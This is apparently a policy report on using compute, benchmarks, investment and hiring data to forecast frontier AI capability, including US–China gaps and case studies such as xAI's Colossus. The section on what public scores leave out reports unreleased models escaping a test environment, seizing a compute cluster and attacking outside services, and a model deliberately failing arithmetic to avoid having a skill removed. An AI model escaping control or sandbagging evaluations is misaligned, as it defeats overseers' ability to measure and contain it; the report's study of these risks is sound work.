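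The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), in December 2025. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder alternative in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). These reports could help identify suspicious customers, but officials would still not know how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. The pending bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass.

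## Statistical tests of how well compute predicts capability

A government with complete records of who uses which chips would still have to estimate how capable the models trained on them will be. Researchers have tested how well compute predicts this by comparing past models' training compute with their benchmark scores.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

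ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures better methods that spread to everyone, the developer effect captures a developer's lasting advantages, and the model effect is whatever remains.

The coefficient means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, from 10% to 20%, or from 90% to 95%. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the 69% could plausibly be anything from 60% to 76%. At its long-run pace, frontier training compute grows tenfold about every 17 months.

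Additional compute seems to improve scores less for the largest models. Among major developers' models with above-median compute, the coefficient is 0.47, so ten times the compute corresponds to a score rising from 50% to 61%. Returns may diminish at that scale, but errors in the compute figures would also lower the coefficient, and outsiders' estimates are least accurate for the largest models.

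Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% is a share of the differences between models, with developer effects accounting for another 14% and model effects for 47%. The frontier figure is the share of an individual model's score that came from the compute term. That share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

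The 32% is low partly because many models in the sample are variants that developers made by lightly retraining a shared base model, so they have nearly the same compute but different scores. A government that watched only a few leading developers would avoid some but not all of this noise. Even after accounting for developer and period, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Training compute takes roughly two and a half years to grow 41-fold, and a gap of that size corresponds to the difference between scores of 50% and 78%.

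### Two models at the frontier

The 80% to 90% figure is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best model's compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That growth adds 2.9 to the log-odds, which is more than the total improvement of 2.5.

Both ends of that comparison are doubtful. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample for its period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was better and took about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 15 to 60 times the estimates based on OpenAI's spending and on benchmark scores. With those lower estimates and the same coefficient, compute would account for 60% to 80% of the improvement.

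Mertens and colleagues knew that the website's figures were uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without them, and compute was still the largest factor. But the best model in this version is DeepSeek-V3, which they list at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI puts it at 3.4 × 10²⁴. Counting all of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones would give the higher figure. If they did this, correcting the error would cut compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of a total improvement of 1.8. Similar errors for other models could have distorted the coefficient.

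Based on the paper's coefficients, a normal year's fivefold growth in compute adds 0.55 to the log-odds, and shared improvements in methods add about 0.43. By this estimate, compute accounts for a little over half of yearly progress, excluding any one company's advantages.

The data also don't cover a major change in how developers improve models. They end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute such models use when answering. When they added these models, their estimate of how much frontier progress depended on training compute fell, though compute was still the largest factor. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from later stages of training on a single base model.

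The relationship between training compute and capability has become looser among newer models. Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139 and the July version scored 145, although Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also scored 145 that November, six points above Grok 3, which had used about 80 times as much compute.

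### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress, measured as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, vary widely.

One way to estimate the rate is to choose a capability level and find the models that reached it with less and less compute. Usually only a few models qualify, so the estimates can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year.

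Others use statistical models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale, the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The variable k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share the same methods. The average k across the three families was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

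That result depends heavily on k. The annual fall is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Epoch AI collects other estimates, including a well-known one by Anson Ho and others (2024), one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and one by Scher (2025). The table adds a figure for Mertens and colleagues, who found a 7.5-fold gain between periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart.

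| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | 3.5× | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher's overall guess | 20× | 2–200× |

Some of the differences come from what researchers count. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI tries to include later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in its guess. The estimation methods also share a weakness. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers' methods were equally good at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

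Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of efficiency gains, all roughly threefold to fourfold a year, measure quite different things. Two concern the efficiency of training, and the third concerns the efficiency of running models, which improves mostly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

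A more basic problem is that better methods may need more compute to yield large gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain each, whatever the scale. But switching from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

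Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, that better methods have increased training efficiency 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes that help more as compute grows, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold. If this is right, part of the steady progress attributed to better methods in a statistical model is due to growth in compute, and limits on compute would also slow the gains from better methods.

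The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared data and model designs from 2019 with much newer ones and found that the newer data brought more improvement than the newer designs, although they caution against a naive reading of the result.

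### Compute against the calendar

Compute data are worth collecting for forecasts only if they predict capability better than a simple extrapolation over time, which requires no chip records. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested this on 38 models. They split the models into four groups by release date, used the oldest group to predict the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated the process.

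Across all the models, compute predicted scores better than release date did, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points compared with 15. When Pimpale and colleagues looked only at the frontier, meaning the best model for a given date or amount of compute, release date was usually the better predictor. They predicted scores either directly or in two steps, through an intermediate measure of capability. That measure was either a rating from a site where people vote on models' answers or a summary of each model's results on several benchmarks.

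| Method | Error from compute (points) | Error from date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through people's votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These differences could be partly chance, because few of the 38 models were at the frontier. But date does have an advantage: because frontier compute has grown fairly steadily, the date indicates roughly how much compute the best models use, as well as how far methods have improved. The date is also public. Pimpale and colleagues used only the date when they later forecast how well AI agents would do at tasks such as software development, because developers no longer disclosed the compute behind most frontier models.

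Date-based forecasts can still miss a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Data on pretraining compute wouldn't have improved the forecast much, since OpenAI made its gains without a larger base model.

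Compute is more useful for comparing models from about the same time. Mertens and colleagues' coefficient of 0.79 controls for release period and is four times its standard error. A rough calculation with 13 of the 2025 models in Epoch AI's data shows the same pattern. Compute alone accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their ECI scores and release date alone for about a third, but together they account for more than half. Thirteen models are too few for much confidence, and some of the compute estimates are speculative.

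Compute data should also help when growth in compute departs from its trend, a case the back-tests didn't examine. Frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year in Ho and colleagues' units, and about 0.30 of that would come from better methods even if training compute stayed the same. If compute stopped growing for a year, a forecast based only on the date would overestimate capability by about five months of progress at the usual rate. The error would be larger if better methods also depend on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A government with compute data could see the slowdown and correct its forecast.

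### China's lag in months

China is a useful test because its developers have much less compute than American ones. The United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the Institute for Progress projects a tenfold gap between the two countries' top developers. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, so a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth. Leading developers' compute grows faster, roughly fourfold a year in OpenAI's case, so a tenfold gap equals about 20 months.

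The capability gap is much shorter. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's testing center, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

In July 2026, Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

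Some of the most optimistic figures for China are percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These figures can't be converted directly into months, because the percentage gap between models shrinks as they approach a benchmark's maximum score, even if one remains just as many months behind.

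A gap in months can mean how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Published figures usually give the first. If progress speeds up, a six-month gap represents a larger difference in capability than it used to.

A lag of seven or eight months is roughly what the compute gap predicts if Chinese developers' methods are as good as American ones. In Ho and colleagues' equation, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of capability. The frontier rises 0.55 units a year, so this equals about eight months of progress. The three Llama families give a range of 6 to 10 months, and Mertens and colleagues' coefficients give about 10 months. If the compute gap is sevenfold, Ho and colleagues' average gives about 7 months. The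 close match is partly luck, given how uncertain these inputs are. But it means that Chinese developers can be only months behind their American rivals by keeping up with their methods, without needing better ones.

### How Chinese developers keep up

There is little evidence that Chinese developers are generally more efficient. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, Alibaba's Qwen models used compute about 7 times as efficiently as small developers' models, compared with about 6 times for Google, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain. DeepSeek's figure of 2.3 is probably too low because of how the paper seems to have counted parameters.

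Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that a shortage of compute makes companies better at inventing new methods. Testing ideas takes compute, and richer companies can pay more for talent. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Open publication and other ways of copying ideas explain more of the lag. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months fits this cycle better than a constant lag. But American companies can read Chinese papers too, so publication mostly keeps the two countries'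 methods at a similar level. Even a developer that understands an advance immediately may need about three months to train a new model.

Distillation is different because it helps the follower more than the leader. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a campaign to extract American capabilities. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls, but Anthropic competes with these companies and has accused three of them of copying its models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique in the industry, which bears on whether it is legitimate rather than on how much it helps.

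Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold, though not tenfold. It requires a modest amount of data: developers can distill DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. If distillation cuts compute by a factor of three, the lag shortens by about four months under Ho and colleagues' equation.

Distilled models may do worse on tasks that their developers didn't target, and Kimi K3's results are consistent with that. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On another test, the American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. This doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, since Moonshot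 may have spent less on training for cyber tasks. Either way, an average lag of six months would mislead a government worried about cyberattacks.

The American crackdown on distillation may provide a better test. The White House has issued a policy memo, Congress is considering legislation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to coordinate, according to Fudan University. If these measures work and the compute gap stays the same, the effect of distillation should show up as a longer lag.

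The compute gap may change, though. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it changed little up to early 2026, and thinks this is why the capability gap also changed little. If American developers' compute advantage grew to thirtyfold, Ho and colleagues' equation would put China about a year behind, even if its developers kept up with American methods.

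## Compute compared with benchmarks, investment and hiring as early signals

Compute is at best a rough guide to capability, so a government would want other evidence to check it against. It could watch models' benchmark scores, the money AI companies raise and spend, and the researchers they hire. It could also track how much of their research these companies hand over to AI, since that could raise capability without a matching rise in compute.

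### Turning test scores into a trend

Benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because the best models all get nearly perfect scores. The ECI, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks, gets around this by putting old and new benchmarks on one scale. For each pair of a model and a benchmark, Ho and colleagues assume that:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

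A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models released years apart may have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through models released in between. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

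A single index hides differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A government worried about one ability, such as hacking, would still need narrower tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, this "time horizon" was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved around a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed another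 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Capability scores and time horizons mostly agree. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting the scores into time horizons fits the data well (R² = 0.85) and puts GPT-5's time horizon at about three hours. A government that tracked both measures would therefore have less independent evidence than it might think.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the time horizon estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

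Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in time horizons could partly reflect a range where difficulty rises little with task length.

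### How long it takes to notice an acceleration

Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, then tested how soon they could detect it. Their method fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and it flags an acceleration if the later line is steep enough. With a realistic amount of noise, it detected the change within two to three months.

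But the method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where progress hadn't sped up. If a government thought there was a one-in-five chance that the pace of progress had doubled, and the method always caught a real doubling, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen.

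The acceleration in AI capabilities took much longer to confirm than the simulations suggest. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) appeared 19 months later. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later scores. On three measures, a separate line for reasoning models fitted best and showed progress two to three times as fast. The fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

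The delay arose partly because the ECI didn't exist in 2024. In Epoch AI's current data, OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, scores 137, within the range the old trend predicted. o1, released in December, scores 143, well above the range's upper limit of 139. An analyst with today's index could have suspected a change within about three months, although the old trend line was fitted partly to models that came out later.

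The latest scores are harder to interpret. The trend for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. It predicted a record of about 168 in early November 2026, with a 90% range that reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the trend but only at the edge of the range. Epoch AI has also changed its scoring method since it fitted the trend. The change moved scores by about a point on average, which is enough to put Fable 5.2 inside or outside the range.

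### What public scores leave out

Evaluators can run benchmarks on a model only once it exists, and public results usually come later. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a time horizon only after the model is public. METR also skips some important models. In mid-2026, for example, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, although the Pro version had set an ECI record that April.

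Models also become too capable for the tests to measure well. METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new evaluations include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

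The most capable model may also be unreleased. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it seven months later. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Public rankings didn't include those models.

At the current trend of 14 ECI points a year, each month that a developer holds back its best model adds a little over one point to the gap between its internal and public models. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would add twice as much. Toner and colleagues consider this gap one of the easier indicators to collect, but companies would have to disclose it.

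Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic problems wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove the skill. These are old models, and neither experiment shows how often such behavior distorts ordinary benchmarks. But the results make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

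Government testing before release can recover some of the lost time. If a developer hands over a model a month before launch and the tests take two weeks, officials get about two weeks' warning. They would get more warning by testing the model when the developer first uses it internally. Government testers can also look for a particular danger and use classified knowledge that outside evaluators lack. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

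Access doesn't guarantee an early answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after the July date. Pre-release testing also depends on cooperation, so American officials can't expect it to cover Chinese models.

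### Following the money

Much investment data repeats compute data. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, the same money appears in Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue. If chip prices rise, both figures overstate the growth in compute. Capital spending also includes land, buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

Spending plans can give more warning than accounts of past spending, but they are easy to misread. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 13 gigawatts. Stargate's Abilene site currently has 0.8 gigawatts. The announcement showed the scale of OpenAI's ambition, but not how much compute the company would have by any given date. Construction at Abilene had begun in mid-2024, so the announcement wasn't the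 first sign of the project either.

Fundraising has sometimes given earlier warning than compute. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Microsoft revealed the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI only nine days before the paper. An observer who followed funding could have noticed OpenAI much earlier, but would not have known what the model could do.

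Funding rounds reveal less about developers whose parent company can fund them. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, so DeepSeek did not need outside investors. Google also funds DeepMind's research with its own money.

Revenue can also mislead. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) corrected this to about $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does but OpenAI does not. The revision involved no change in OpenAI's models or chips. Because the two companies count these sales differently, OpenAI's $50 billion is not directly comparable with Anthropic's published revenue.

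Even an accurate revenue figure mostly reflects demand for existing models. Revenue helps a developer pay for its next model, but it can also grow when the developer sells its current model to more customers.

### Following the researchers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, Hoover Institution, 2025) traced the careers of researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. A government that looked for new Chinese competitors by tracking researchers who left the United States would have missed most of these researchers.

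The study came out in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. The earliest of the five papers dates from January 2024, so an analyst could have started the same work a year sooner. But the analyst would have needed a reason to pick DeepSeek from all the Chinese companies publishing AI research. The method also depends on author lists, which companies stop providing when they stop publishing.

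Employees' moves between companies may show which developers are gaining strength. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI at the time, but its Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record in June 2026. The employee moves had correctly favored Anthropic about a year earlier. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic was already widely known to be a frontier developer.

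Staff departures pointed to Anthropic before compute data could have. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and the company announced its launch in May 2021, almost two years before it released Claude to the public. A new company that rents its chips barely appears in records of chip ownership, but it is easy to notice when several senior researchers leave a lab.

The same signal can exaggerate a newcomer's prospects. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team that included well-known OpenAI researchers, and the company raised $2 billion that July. Its first models on Epoch AI's list, released in July 2026, scored 149 and 150 when the record was 162, which put them about a year behind.

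Compute data would have been a reason for more caution. At $2 per H100-hour, the whole $2 billion would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year, or less than 7% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Meta's hiring was a better early signal. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, twelve points below the record. That summer, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new AI lab. In April 2026, its Muse Spark scored 153, six points below the record at the time. Meta had plenty of compute throughout, so its chip purchases alone would not have explained the change. Some of the improvement probably came from adopting reasoning methods that competitors already used, but the new researchers may have helped with that too.

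### When AI does the research

Toner and colleagues list signs that companies are automating AI research and consider three especially useful and feasible to collect: the length of the tasks that models can complete, the speed at which training methods improve, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. They expect some changes in employment to come too late, because a company could sideline its staff before changing whom it hires.

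One item on the list, the share of a developer's research compute used for experiments that AI systems designed, is a form of compute data. A rise in that share would suggest that the developer's leaders trusted the systems' judgment. Cloud providers probably couldn't tell whether a person or an AI system had designed an experiment, so officials would have to ask the developer.

Toner and colleagues also rank research tasks by difficulty, from writing code and running experiments to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. METR's November tests began to fill that gap by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

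The most detailed look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

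Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. They also had less precise information before METR's visit. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup had already passed that mark. IFP found that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend that month but Epoch AI's did not. Anthropic may have noticed a real acceleration first, or its benchmarks may have overstated how fast it was progressing.

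People also disagree about what METR's findings imply. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. The models' poor results at designing evaluations are a reason to doubt this, since research needs good judgment as well as fast coding. But forecasters have also been too cautious. By February, a METR researcher writing on Planned Obsolescence considered their own mid-January predictions about software engineering in 2026 much too conservative.

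Automated research would weaken the link between training compute and capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute accounts for about half of normal frontier progress. If automation doubled the rate of progress while compute kept growing at the same rate, compute's share would fall to about a quarter. After one year, a capability forecast based on the old relationship would be too low by a year of normal progress.

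Total compute could matter more, however, if AI systems do the research, because they need chips to run on. Toner and colleagues expect that a developer with more compute could run more of these systems in parallel, or run them faster. That is another reason to track how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers.

### Combining the signals

Officials can best use one signal to correct another when the two have different sources of error. Compute data can reveal a large developer that hasn't released its best model, and benchmark scores can reveal a small developer with unusually good methods. Hiring can point to a new company before it has many chips, and compute data can then show whether it has enough to compete. If capabilities start improving faster but compute growth doesn't speed up, officials have a reason to ask about new methods or automated research.

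Other combinations offer less protection. Prices affect both chip sales and capital spending. The ECI and time horizons both favor tasks with checkable answers, and neither covers secret models. Fundraising and hiring both favor famous researchers, so together they would have made Thinking Machines look stronger than it was and given little warning of DeepSeek. A developer that automated its research in secret, on chips it already had, could escape all of these signals, and officials would need information from inside the company to detect it.

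| Signal | Lead time | Coverage | Size of error | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | One to three years from land clearing; six weeks to six months from chip sales | Most chip sales; about half of operating compute at known sites | Often a factor of 1.4 to 2; larger for China | Good for sites, weaker for users, poor for capabilities |
| Public benchmarks | None | Most leading public models; no secret ones | A few ECI points; very large for the longest time horizons | Identifies a model and some of its abilities |
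| Government testing before release | Weeks; months if it starts with internal use | Developers that cooperate | Unknown if models hide abilities | Best of all: a named model and a particular danger |
| Investment | Months to years | Listed companies and announced deals | 40% from accounting alone in OpenAI's case; larger for spending plans | Identifies a company but not a capability |
| Hiring | One to two years in the best cases | Researchers with public careers | Too few cases to measure | Identifies a company and sometimes its research direction |
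| Signs of automated research | Unproven; possibly months | Detailed outside evidence from one developer | METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace | Shows the pace of progress inside a company |

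## Capability jumps that compute data did and did not foreshadow

Five episodes from 2024 to 2026 can be used to test whether compute data would have given a government warning of a particular jump, which averages over many models can't show. They are xAI's arrival as a frontier developer, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the record scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

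These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous, partly for having surprised people. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the five cases include only three of them (o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5). Most of the others were small steps close to the trend. The cases can show how compute data succeed or fail as a warning, but not how often.

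Hindsight is another problem. The ECI and Epoch AI's data center database both date from 2025, so nobody had today's scores or site estimates when the earlier events happened.

### Colossus and xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The table shows what the public could learn about its computing power before its models reached the frontier.

| Date | Event | What an observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
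| May 2024 | xAI raises $6 billion | It can afford 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion |
| June 2024 | xAI chooses a site in Memphis | A large cluster is coming, but the date is unclear |
| September 2, 2024 | Musk announces that 100,000 H100s are online | A 90-day training run could use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| October 28, 2024 | Nvidia confirms the number of chips and their use | xAI is training its Grok models on the cluster |

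The funding figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches ‘Colossus’ AI training system with 100,000 Nvidia chips* (2024), and the confirmation from an NVIDIA press release (2024). In September 2024, the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimate would have stood out because it was about eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July. It was also a good forecast, since Epoch AI now estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

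Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had built the cluster to train Grok 3, "potentially the next leader in AI models". But Semafor reported that industry experts at the time doubted whether xAI had the electricity or the skill to run so many chips at once, and that one thought Musk might be exaggerating. The doubts about electricity were reasonable, because a site with 100,000 H100s needs more than 150 megawatts. Even so, people with knowledge of the project told Semafor that all 100,000 chips were soon running together.

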